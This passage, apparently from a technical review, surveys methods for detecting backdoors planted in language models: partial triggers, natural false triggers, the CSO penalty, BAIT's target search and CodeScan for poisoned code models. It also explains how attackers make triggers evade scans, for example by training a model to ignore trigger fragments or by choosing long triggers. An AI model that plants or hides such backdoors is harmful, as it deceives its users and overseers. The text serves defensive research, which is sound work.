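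In gemma-3-270m, a small Google model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens. Incomplete triggers sometimes worked in Phi-4-mini, but less often. The researchers found no clear relation between how much of the trigger was needed and either model size or fine-tuning method.

The figure for the Google model is an average over different tokens, which probably did not contribute equally. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the "|" character alone was enough to activate the backdoor in that model. A search needs only one such token, because the defender can find it by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

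*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much each word in a two-word trigger contributes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B to give a target label to texts containing "James Bond". The full name worked on 87% of test examples, "James" alone on 43%, and "Bond" alone on 41%. Without the trigger, the model gave the target label by mistake about 20% of the time.

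"James" and "Bond" each add 21 to 23 percentage points to the success rate alone, and together they add about 67, more than the sum of the two. Part of the effect therefore requires both words, but finding either one would still produce a clear improvement during a search. Reversing the order to "Bond James" made the trigger much less effective, while variants such as "Jim Bond" kept part of its effect. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the model on several similar triggers at once, the success rate of "James" alone rose to 71%.

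Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, reported that substitute words also activate backdoors. They used two chat models with backdoors that made them answer requests they would normally refuse, and tried ten alternatives to each planted trigger on 50 requests. The alternatives were pieces of the planted trigger rather than unrelated words. The table gives the success rates for two of the three triggers they tested:

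| Text in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| year: 2024 | 60% | 42% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that the trigger of a backdoored model is not unique. The Qwen results support this fairly well. Since "gic" worked on only 6% of requests, the model evidently refuses most of them without an effective trigger, so the 38% for "BadMag" must come mainly from the backdoor. The Llama results are harder to interpret, because every fragment of every trigger worked on at least 30% of requests. Fine-tuning may have made that model less likely to refuse even without a trigger, and the comparison has no trigger-free control to test this. With 50 requests per entry, differences of a few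 percentage points mean little in either model.

All three experiments counted outputs. A gradient search uses the loss, which can reveal smaller effects. If part of a trigger raises the target's probability from 1% to 5%, the model still rarely produces the target, but the loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0. A search may therefore get some signal from incomplete triggers even when the model appears to ignore them.

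### Models trained to ignore fragments

The models in the experiments above were not trained to ignore incomplete triggers. The poisoned examples contained the whole phrase and the clean ones contained none of it, so a model could do well in training by responding to any distinctive part. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use additional training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

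An attacker may want a trigger that gives no signal until it is complete even if nobody scans the model, because a backdoor that responds to fragments can activate by accident in ordinary use and be discovered. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) splits the trigger into several keys and explicitly aims for a backdoor that stays inactive unless all of them are present.

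The choice of trigger phrase also affects how precisely a model learns when to show the planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) poisoned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B with each candidate trigger and compared the results. With short medical phrases, the behaviour often appeared on inputs that didn't contain the trigger, even though the phrases are rare in ordinary text. With long, structured phrases, it was largely confined to inputs that contained the trigger. An attacker who wants a precise trigger therefore has a reason to choose a long one, which is also the hardest kind to find if its parts give no signal.

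Shen and colleagues ran the best test of a gradient search on such models. They used DBS to scan 20 clean film-review classifiers and 20 backdoored with SOS, the attack that trains a model to ignore parts of its trigger. The losses of the backdoored and clean models were much closer together than for the other attacks. According to Shen and colleagues, training on fragments shrinks the low-loss region around the trigger, which corresponds to a narrower well in the example above.

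DBS still classified 35 of the 40 models correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%. If the trigger had given no signal at all, DBS would have classified about 20 correctly on average. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%.

This result shows that DBS can detect such backdoors, but not that it can recover their triggers. In this experiment, Shen and colleagues counted any loss below 1 as a sign of a backdoor, and a sequence with a loss just below 1 would usually fail to activate the backdoor.

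Kaneko varied the number of separate strings that had to appear in the same input to trigger the backdoor, from one to ten. The training data included inputs with some of the strings missing. As the number of strings grew, the attacker needed more poisoned examples to install the backdoor.

To imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, Kaneko ran PICCOLO on the backdoored model and used the strings it found to build inputs that might set off the backdoor. The model's response to each input then served as its label, and a second model learned the trigger rule from these labels. The experiment measured how many examples the second model needed to reach 95% accuracy:

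- With one or two strings, it needed no more examples than with perfect labels.
- With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many.
- With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

PICCOLO remained useful for triggers of up to eight strings, which suggests that training on incomplete triggers leaves considerable traces of the individual strings. If these triggers had given no signal until they were complete, PICCOLO should have failed at three or four strings, where the number of combinations is already enormous. However, Kaneko gave PICCOLO the exact target text, which a defender normally doesn't have. Kaneko also measured how well the second model learned the rule, not whether PICCOLO's strings matched the planted ones.

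### How common all-or-nothing triggers are

All-or-nothing triggers appear to be rare in models that an attacker poisoned in the ordinary way. Incomplete triggers worked to some degree in every model family that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, and single words or fragments did so in the other two experiments. When a gradient search fails on such a model, the defender should first suspect a problem with the search, such as a poor starting point or a false solution between tokens.

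Training a model not to respond to fragments of its trigger makes the trigger stricter and scans less reliable. Even so, the search still found a usable signal for most of the models in one test and for triggers of up to eight strings in the other. The only backdoors known to give no usable signal are built into the weights or the training randomness using cryptography.

This can't give a percentage for real attacks, because researchers planted all of these backdoors. An attacker who expects a scan also has more reason than most of these researchers had to train the model not to respond to parts of the trigger. A low loss on part of a trigger is therefore good evidence to follow up, but a flat loss everywhere doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

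## Ordinary words mistaken for triggers

A search can also fail because too many sequences have a low loss. A word such as "magnificent", which pushes any sentiment model toward "positive", can cause a false alarm in a clean model and rank ahead of the planted trigger in a backdoored one. Longer candidates make this worse. According to Liu and colleagues, an optimiser can easily find a sequence of words that flips every review to one label, even in a clean model.

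### Where the planted trigger ranks

Li and colleagues measured the problem on their backdoored Flan-T5-small, whose trigger is "Tell me seriously." They scored each candidate z for the target "positive" by its margin:

M(z) = average over the clean negative reviews of p(negative) − p(positive), with z added to the review

A margin of 1 means the model assigns all probability to the correct answer, and −1 means it assigns all probability to the target. The strongest candidates therefore have the lowest margins.

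Li and colleagues ranked all of the roughly 30,000 single tokens, so a poor search can't explain the result. "Effective" came first with a margin of 0.241, followed by words such as "adept" and "Handy". The trigger word "seriously" came 830th, with a margin of 0.798. The table shows the best token for each label in this model and in a clean one:

| Model | Best token for "positive" | Margin | Best token for "negative" | Margin |
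|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Effective | 0.241 | bland | 0.064 |
| Clean | loves | 0.306 | awful | 0.084 |

A scan that picks the label with the lowest margin would wrongly identify "negative" as the attacker's target. Looking for a large gap between the two labels' margins doesn't help either, because the gap is larger in the clean model (0.22) than in the backdoored one (0.18).

The full trigger does much better than "seriously" alone. Its margin is −0.988, which corresponds to an average probability of about 99.4% for "positive". But it ranks only 1,892nd among three-token sequences, behind sequences such as "rolls deeply eficient" (−0.9990) and "MUST seriously rivet" (−0.9989). The best sequence in the clean model reaches −0.9967, so the best margins in the two models are almost the same.

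Ordinary words are a serious problem for scanners that rely on the lowest loss. Training pushed the planted trigger's loss close to zero, as Shen and colleagues assume, but three well-chosen words of praise also have a loss close to zero.

### Why banning words doesn't work

One remedy is to ban words that naturally suggest the target. Few domains have a complete list of such words, so a defender might use a language model to build one. The defender gives the model each token on its own and bans every token for which the model assigns the target a high probability.

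In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues made such lists using Flan-T5-small before any fine-tuning. The list for "positive" contained 1,789 tokens with a cutoff of 85%, and 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary, with a cutoff of 65%. They used a cutoff of 80% in their experiments, and some positive words in other languages still got through.

A list of banned words made with the suspect model is likely to include the trigger. Given "seriously" on its own, the backdoored Flan-T5-small assigns "positive" a probability of at least 98%, so a cutoff of 80% or 90% would ban the trigger the defender is looking for.

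The defender could instead ban a fixed number of tokens, the ones ranked highest by this probability. The real trigger, "seriously", ranks 521st, so the defender could ban at most 520 tokens without banning it too. But 829 tokens have a better margin than "seriously", so at least 309 of these false triggers would remain.

PICCOLO, like DBS, can use a clean reference model to reject such words, but only if the defender has one.

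### Penalising a shift toward the target class

The method in *CSO-LLM* is based on an idea from image scanning. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, 2025) starts from the fact that every class has ordinary features that make the model choose it, but only the backdoor's target class also gets a contribution from the trigger. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) adds a penalty to steer the search away from ordinary features. The scores of the other classes should then fall sharply, while the target class keeps the part of its score that comes from the trigger.

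For text, Li and colleagues compute the penalty from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. For the target "positive", the steps are:

1. Run the model on a clean negative review and record the activations at one middle layer as a vector.
2. Add the candidate to the review, run the model again, and subtract the first vector from the second. The difference is the shift that the candidate causes.
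3. Record the vector for a clean positive review and subtract the negative review's vector from it. This gives the direction from the negative review to the positive one.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the shift and this direction.
5. Repeat for all pairs of negative and positive reviews. The average similarity is the penalty C(z).

The search then looks for the candidate with the lowest value of

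J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A word of praise should move the activations toward those of a positive review, which gives it a high penalty. A planted trigger can change the answer without doing so, because the model learned to respond to it separately.

The choice of direction in step 3 matters. Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, with a negative review at (0, 10) and a positive one at (1, 10). The second number is large for both reviews and has nothing to do with sentiment. The table compares two possible penalties:

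| Candidate | Shift it causes | Similarity to the direction from the negative to the positive review | Similarity to the direction from zero to the positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| magnificent | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Planted trigger | (−0.1, 0.5) | −0.20 | 0.96 |

The penalty falls on "magnificent", as it should, when the direction is measured from the negative review. When the direction is measured from zero, it mostly reflects what the two reviews have in common, so the penalty falls mainly on the trigger. Li and colleagues tested both versions on real models and found the one measured from zero much less effective.

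In the backdoored Flan-T5-small, C is 0.327 for "Effective" and 0.100 for "seriously". With λ set to 50, J is 0.241 + 16.35 = 16.6 for "Effective" and 0.798 + 5.0 = 5.8 for "seriously". "Effective" drops from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to second. Since M can only lie between −1 and 1, a penalty this strong decides most of the ranking of single tokens. (Some of the other published ranks don't match the printed scores, so the exact positions may not be reliable.)

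The first form of the method, from September 2025, compared the activations for the candidate alone with those for clean examples of the target class. It didn't measure a shift, and it still needed a list of banned words. Li and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean copies of Flan-T5-small. It ranked "seriously" among the top five tokens in every backdoored copy. They list three-token results for two of the copies. The full trigger ranked second in one and first in the other, where it was just ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

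### Growing the trigger one token at a time

The 2026 method doesn't need to know the trigger's length. For each possible target, it works as follows:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary by J and keep the best 20.
2. Insert every token in the vocabulary at every possible position in each of the 20, score the longer sequences, and keep the best 20.
3. Repeat step 2 until another token improves the best score by less than 5%.
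4. Average the margins of the five best sequences, leaving out the penalty.

The scan then compares these averages across the targets. If there are only a few classes, it reports a backdoor when the model's confidence in one target is above a threshold. With five or more classes, it checks whether one target is a statistical outlier.

For a three-token trigger and 58,000 English tokens, this search tests about 5.9 million sequences per target, while a full search would test almost 200 trillion. The penalty makes such a small pool possible. If tokens were ranked by margin alone, the pool would need at least 830 places to include "seriously", and the second step would take over 40 times as much compute.

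The search also relies on part of the trigger having an effect by itself, as "seriously" does here. It would probably miss a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

This version uses no gradients. Li and colleagues also built a faster version that runs gradient descent on free embedding vectors, adding one at a time. It can detect a backdoor but can't recover the trigger, because the vectors don't have to correspond to real tokens.

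### A comparison with earlier scanners

Li and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into seven topics, with "politics" as the attacker's target. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in two ways. For ten models, they added it only to questions about politics and kept the correct labels. For ten others, they added it to questions on other topics and labelled those questions "politics". They also trained ten clean models.

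The first two results columns give the number of planted tokens each method recovered, out of 30. The other columns give the number of models, out of ten. A detection counted only if the scanner also identified the right target.

| Method | Tokens recovered, correct labels | Tokens recovered, false labels | Backdoors detected, correct labels | Backdoors detected, false labels | Clean models flagged |
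|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, token search | 25 | 30 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| CSO, free embeddings | – | – | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Token search, penalty measured from zero | 12 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Token search, no penalty | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DBS | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| UAT | 8 | 0 | – | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| CLIBE | – | – | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The best evidence for the penalty comes from running an otherwise identical search without it. That search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target in a backdoored model.

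The token search without a penalty did recover a different trigger, the single token "mb", in all 20 models that contained it. UAT recovered it in 12 and DBS in none. On this seven-topic task, ordinary words therefore seem to hinder the search more when the trigger is a phrase of common words than when it is a rare token.

The results were similar across the study's four models and two tasks. The new method always recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously", while DBS recovered at most three. In total, the token search with CSO flagged 5 of 80 clean models, PICCOLO 8, DBS 54 and CLIBE 56.

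PICCOLO did much better on film reviews than on the seven topics. With Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller version of the same model, it detected seven to nine of every ten models with the phrase and flagged no clean ones. It recovered few of the planted tokens, but it isn't designed to recover the exact phrase.

The figures for DBS are far below those Shen and colleagues reported, and several differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues don't say whether their run of DBS used a clean reference model for sentiment, as the original did. They also kept most of the original settings, which may not suit models this large. A badly chosen detection threshold could cause false alarms, but it wouldn't explain why DBS recovered almost none of the planted tokens.

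An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Li and colleagues ran every baseline themselves and had more reason to tune their own method. They increased DBS's search from 200 to 500 steps, which should have helped it. They also shortened PICCOLO's trigger from seven words to three and lowered its learning rate, and the effects of those changes are harder to predict.

The paper may also contain a copying error, because it gives exactly the same three-token recovery figures for all three token searches when Qwen3-4B classifies film reviews. The other experiments support the same conclusion, but the exact numbers for this model are uncertain.

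Each result also covers only ten clean models, so a single false alarm is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 45%. The total of 5 false alarms in 80 models is more informative, but the models come from only two datasets and the study used only two main triggers. Every model was a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers.

The token search is slow as well. On Qwen3-0.6B with two classes, one scan took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on an A100 graphics card. DBS took 8 minutes, the CSO version with free embeddings took 20, PICCOLO took 60 and UAT took 75. The token search's running time grows in proportion to the number of classes, so scanning the same model with seven classes would take more than three days.

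### When the trigger is itself a word of praise

The penalty is based on the assumption that an attacker avoids words that naturally suggest the target. To test cases where the attacker doesn't, Li and colleagues trained ten copies of Qwen3-0.6B with the trigger "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent". Both triggers had an attack success rate of 100%. The token search detected all ten models with "magnificent", and the version with free embeddings detected eight. Neither method detected any model with "fabulous magnificent".

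Li and colleagues argue that such an attacker gives up secrecy. They tried 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", in place of the trigger. These words had a median success rate of 42% in models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", compared with 13% in models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously". A user might therefore set off the backdoor by accident with ordinary praise.

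ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text read less naturally, also caught both trigger words in live inputs. That protects a model in use, but it doesn't help an owner decide beforehand whether to trust it. An owner who uses CSO for that earlier check could still miss the trigger, because the words CSO penalises may include the attacker's.

### Triggers in models nobody tampered with

Some researchers treat false triggers as vulnerabilities in their own right and call them natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang et al., 2022) reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) found that scanners for image models could wrongly flag hundreds of clean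 TrojAI models. The paper's own check removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors in language models for computer code. They used a scanner based on GCG to find variable and function names that change a clean model's output. On the task of spotting vulnerable code, the names they found worked on 3% to 74% of inputs, depending on the model and the target. Triggers the researchers planted in the same three types of model worked on nearly all inputs. On tasks where the model writes text or code, most natural triggers worked on less than 10% of inputs.

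A scanner could therefore reject most natural triggers in these code models by requiring a very high success rate. That would not work for the film-review model, where three ordinary words give the target a probability above 99%.

Chen and colleagues also compared planted and natural triggers inside CodeBERT, a BERT-like model trained on code. In the last layer, planted triggers moved the activations by an average distance of 7.8, and natural ones by 2.8. Inputs with planted triggers formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with normal ones. This fits the idea behind CSO that a planted trigger works differently from an ordinary word, although Chen and colleagues measured how far the activations moved, not whether they moved toward the target class.

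Natural triggers seem to come largely from the training data. In a code-search model, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" raised the rank of code in searches that contained the word "file". In the training data, "filename" occurs unusually often with descriptions that contain "file". When Chen and colleagues removed "filename" from the trigger, the code's average position fell from 31% to 41% of the way down the results. Removing other parts usually had a smaller effect.

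When used alone, the words most strongly associated with a target worked only slightly better than random words. Banning them would not be enough, because the trigger's effect depends on the combination of words. Changing the batch size, learning rate and other training settings made little difference.

Natural triggers often carried over to other models trained on the same data, though they usually became weaker. This helps explain why a clean reference model can expose false triggers, but it will miss some because the effect weakens.

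A clean model can also have many natural triggers. Chen and colleagues' scanner, ScanNBT, searches until the success rate has not improved for ten rounds. It then saves the best trigger, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again. In one test on CodeBERT, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for the original scanner, and the triggers were about equally effective. A defender who dismisses one false trigger and searches again may therefore find another.

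Retraining can remove natural triggers as well as planted ones. UniXcoder was the code model most affected on the vulnerability task. Retraining it on correctly labeled examples containing the recovered triggers reduced the triggers' average success rate from 68.1% to 1.2%, while accuracy on normal code stayed at 65.6%. An owner can therefore repair a model without knowing whether anyone tampered with it, but the repair covers only the triggers that the search found.

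## Generative models, where the malicious output is unknown too

A scan of a classifier can try every label as the target, but the target of a model that writes free text can be any sentence. The defender must then find both the trigger and the target, and each is hard to find without the other. One option is to search for the target alone, which works surprisingly well when the backdoor always produces the same sentence.

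### Too many targets to try

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a backdoored model that answers a question about voting with "Michael! He is the best!" The paper counts seven tokens in this target for LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, sequences of that length, and each would need its own trigger search.

Knowing the target would still leave a harder search than the one for a classifier. For a trigger b and a target a, the loss is

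L(b, a) = sum over the clean prompts x and the target positions k of −ln P( aₖ | x ⊕ b, a₁ … aₖ₋₁ )

A generative model's trigger has to make the model choose every target token in turn, while a classifier's trigger has to change only one choice. One wrong token usually leads to a different sentence. If each of the seven tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole target appears 48% of the time. The trigger must also work on every prompt, but most jailbreak searches fit the added text to a single prompt.

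### Searching for both at once

Shen and colleagues first tried to optimise the trigger and the target output together. They reasoned that the real trigger makes the model give the same answer to every prompt, so a search can look for a trigger that makes the outputs agree and take the shared output as the target.

The search determines one target token per phase. In phase t, it changes the trigger b to minimise the sum of two terms:

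- The first compares the model's probabilities for output token t between every pair of prompts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
- The second is the sum of −ln P(âₖ) over all prompts and over the target tokens â₁ to âₜ₋₁ chosen in earlier phases. It keeps the new trigger from losing the tokens already found.

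At the end of the phase, the search picks the token with the highest total probability across the prompts, adds it to the target and continues.

The team tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that defends cruelty to animals. They ran GCG, UAT, PEZ and DBS on the joint loss for ten phases of 100 iterations each. The loss fluctuated, especially between phases. After 1,000 iterations, it had settled near 4.5 for all four methods, while the planted trigger and target together give a loss of about 0.1.

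Shen and colleagues suggest that the loss surface becomes more rugged as the number of target tokens grows. But part of the swing comes from the method itself. Every new phase adds a term to the loss, so the loss would jump at the start of a phase even on a smooth surface. The gap between 4.5 and 0.1 is better evidence of failure, since it shows that a far better solution existed and none of the searches reached it.

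Another weakness is that the method fixes each target token after 100 iterations and never reconsiders it. If the search is still far from the trigger at the end of the first phase, it picks a token that the model would write anyway, and the second term then makes every later phase optimize for that wrong token. Agreement between outputs is also poor evidence of a backdoor, because an ordinary instruction such as "Reply only with the word yes" makes a clean model's outputs agree.

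### What the test says about known targets

Shen and colleagues argue that the problem would remain difficult even if the defender knew the target, but in this experiment they didn't run the four methods with the target fixed. They also tested only one model, and each phase had only a fifth of the rounds in a standard GCG run.

Other results suggest that knowing the target helps a good deal. GCG usually made Vicuna-7B produce a fixed string, though it did not have to work across many prompts, and competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge, who had the target texts, found working triggers. The failure of the joint search is therefore mainly evidence of how much harder the search is when the target is unknown.

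### Why the target gives itself away

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built instead, relies on language models being trained to predict each token from all the tokens before it. In a poisoned example, the third target token follows both the trigger and the first two target tokens, so the model learns the target partly as a fixed phrase. Once the phrase has begun, the model tends to complete it even without the trigger.

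Repetition strengthens this effect. In an example from *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three epochs, so the model sees the target 3,000 times and each clean example three times. Wang and colleagues found that backdoored models generate their targets with unusually steady confidence, which they call sequence lock. Their detector monitors a model in use and raises an alarm when ten output tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. This supports the idea that models memorise fixed targets, but Wang and colleagues measured the effect with the trigger present, while BAIT relies on it persisting without the trigger.

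### The theorem

Shen and colleagues state the idea as a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the average probability of target token t when the model has received a prompt and the first t − 1 target tokens. For every t from 2 to the target's length m,

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

where

- ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned,
- α is the average probability of the whole target on poisoned examples,
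- β is the average probability of the correct response on clean examples,
- |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

The theorem assumes that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples, and that the model predicts every token of a response about equally well.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways the first target tokens could have appeared, which are that the prompt contained the trigger or that a clean response started with the same token by chance. For a LLaMA3-8B model, the paper gives ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10. With that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the trigger term is 0.0098 for the second target token and the clean term is 0.0000013, so a response that starts like the target is almost certainly the target. The bound is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth.

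The second part is so small because the proof spreads the model's leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, which treats "We" as no more likely to start a clean response than any other wrong token. If 1% of clean responses began with the target's first word, the bound for the second token would drop from 0.94 to 0.46, and at 5% to 0.15. The bounds for later tokens would drop less, because few clean responses share a longer opening with the target.

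A more basic problem with applying the theorem to a scan is that its proof treats the trigger's presence as uncertain even when the full prompt is given. In fact, a prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't. For a defender's clean prompts alone, the argument gives no useful lower bound. A model could in principle complete the target only when the prompt contains the trigger.

Whether real models behave this way has to be measured. Shen and colleagues took training prompts, 1% to 10% of which the attacker had poisoned, and added the start of the target to them. They then recorded the probability of the next target token in four models. The results closely matched the bound when the backdoor was strong, but diverged from it in LLaMA3-8B, where the backdoor was weaker. The bound itself stays above 0.7. Since most of these prompts had no trigger, the measurements support BAIT better than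 the proof does.

### How BAIT searches

The defender needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, but no gradients or weights. BAIT then tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target:

1. Add the candidate after each clean prompt, as if the model had begun its response with it.
2. Run the model and average its next-token probabilities over the prompts.
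3. Calculate the entropy of this average. If it is 1.0 or more, the prompts have no clear common continuation, so drop the candidate.
4. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the sequence.
5. If the entropy lies in between, try each of the five most probable tokens and run the model one step further. Keep the token that leads to the highest probability at the next step.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens.
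7. Average the probabilities of the tokens that followed the candidate. This average is the sequence's Q-score.

BAIT returns the sequence with the highest Q-score and reports a backdoor if the score is above 0.9.

Step 5 is needed because an average over 20 prompts is imprecise. In one LLaMA2-7B model, the target began with "We have", but averaged over 20 prompts, the probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", scored 0.37 and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts or more, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT finds the right token with only 20 prompts by also checking the token that follows. The most likely token after "are" has a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.99 after "have".

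In a test on two groups of ten models, always taking the top token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took about 50 to 60 minutes per scan. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead kept both at 1.0 and took 9 to 12 minutes.

The number of candidates grows with the vocabulary, not the length of the target. For LLaMA2-7B, the first step takes 640,000 runs of the model, 20 for each token. Gemma-7B, with 256,000 tokens, needs 5.1 million runs, about as many as a full GCG search for one known label. BAIT returns no trigger, but an owner could use the recovered target to start an ordinary trigger search.

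### Results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 open models and three closed ones from OpenAI. For 122 of the open models, they compared it with five trigger-inversion methods adapted to the joint loss. About half of these models had backdoors, most of them with two trigger phrases that both had to be present. The table gives averages over eight groups of models:

| Method | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC | Seconds per scan |
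|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 794 |
| DBS | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1,135 |
| GBDA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 895 |

BAIT's percentages correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The five adapted methods averaged about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In one group of ten LLaMA2-7B models, all five methods flagged every model, including the clean ones.

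The baselines had only 1,000 iterations to search for 20 target tokens, or 50 per token if the team divided them evenly. They almost never found a trigger that made the model write the recovered target exactly, so the team scored partial matches with BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1.

ROC-AUC should depend only on how a method ranks the models, but most of the published values equal the average of the method's accuracy on backdoored models and its accuracy on clean ones, at one fixed threshold. For example, PEZ flagged two of ten backdoored LLaMA2-7B models and no clean ones, which gives the reported 0.60. A badly chosen threshold could therefore have lowered the baselines' results, although Shen and colleagues say that other settings did no better.

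The difference is just as large in the recovered text, which doesn't depend on that threshold. On 20 backdoored models, the targets BAIT recovered had an average BLEU score above 0.8 against the planted ones, while the best baseline reached about 0.2.

BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters, in at most 95 minutes each. It detected one example of each of four other attacks, with Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.23 to 0.57 for the matching clean models. One of these attacks made a translation model refuse to translate and reply "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered this refusal as "Sorry, I can't help you with that".

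BAIT works on the OpenAI models even though their interface reveals only the 20 most probable tokens. It recovered two of the three targets exactly. For the third, "Michael! He is the best!", it correctly judged the model to be backdoored but returned the wrong sentence, one about Michael's impeachment, with a nearly perfect Q-score of 0.992.

### When the target varies

BAIT relies on the target being the same words after every prompt. Shen and colleagues tested it on varied targets by training four models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of the sentence about Michael. In the two models with 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time, and BAIT missed both, with scores of 0.84 and 0.53. In the two with 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both. Varying the target makes a backdoor harder to install as well as harder to find,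 but one that works on half of all triggered prompts can still do damage.

They also trained models to weaken the links between target tokens. The score fell just below 0.9 when they altered 40% of the training data. By then the quality of normal answers had dropped by a third and the target appeared on about a tenth of prompts without the trigger, which an owner would have a good chance of noticing.

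Computer code varies without any such effort. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on 84 code-completion models that attackers' data had taught to write one of three kinds of insecure code. In some models a trigger sets off the behaviour, and in others the surrounding code is enough. The researchers gave BAIT the true first token of the target, which removes the search over the vocabulary. They did the same for CodeScan, their own scanner:

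| Result with the true first token | BAIT | CodeScan |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the insecure code | 36 | 82 |
| Returned something else | 24 | 2 |
| Stopped without a complete result | 24 | 0 |

BAIT succeeded on 36 models, or 42.9%. It failed on the rest largely because insecure code can keep its structure while file and variable names change with the prompt. Suppose the model assigns 100% probability to one next token on each of 20 prompts, but the token is a different file name each time. The averaged distribution gives each name 5%, and its entropy is about 3. BAIT drops the candidate because it can't distinguish this case from one where the model is uncertain about the next token on every prompt.

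Removing the entropy limit wouldn't solve this. In a sequence of ten tokens, one file name with probability 0.05 and nine other tokens with probability 0.99 give an average of 0.896, just under the threshold of 0.9.

Harmless code causes the opposite error. After the token "month", a code model often writes the list of months, whatever the prompt. That list is as predictable as a planted target. BAIT's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the target in a backdoored model and sets no upper limit on the scores of other sequences or of clean models.

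### How CodeScan compares outputs

CodeScan also tries every first token, but it compares the structure of the code instead of the exact words. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. Let the model complete 20 clean prompts, each followed by the candidate.
2. Convert each line of the results into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and replace names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
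3. Group the results line by line according to their structure, and keep a group that clearly outnumbers the others. If none does, go on to the next candidate.
4. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini in the main tests, whether the shared code contains the vulnerability the defender is looking for. If it does, report the model as poisoned.

Step 2 turns two completions that open different files into the same code, so the varying names no longer hide the target. Step 4 rejects predictable but harmless code such as the list of months.

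Yan and colleagues then ran complete scans with a limit of six hours per model. They counted a detection only if the scanner also recovered the right vulnerability. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

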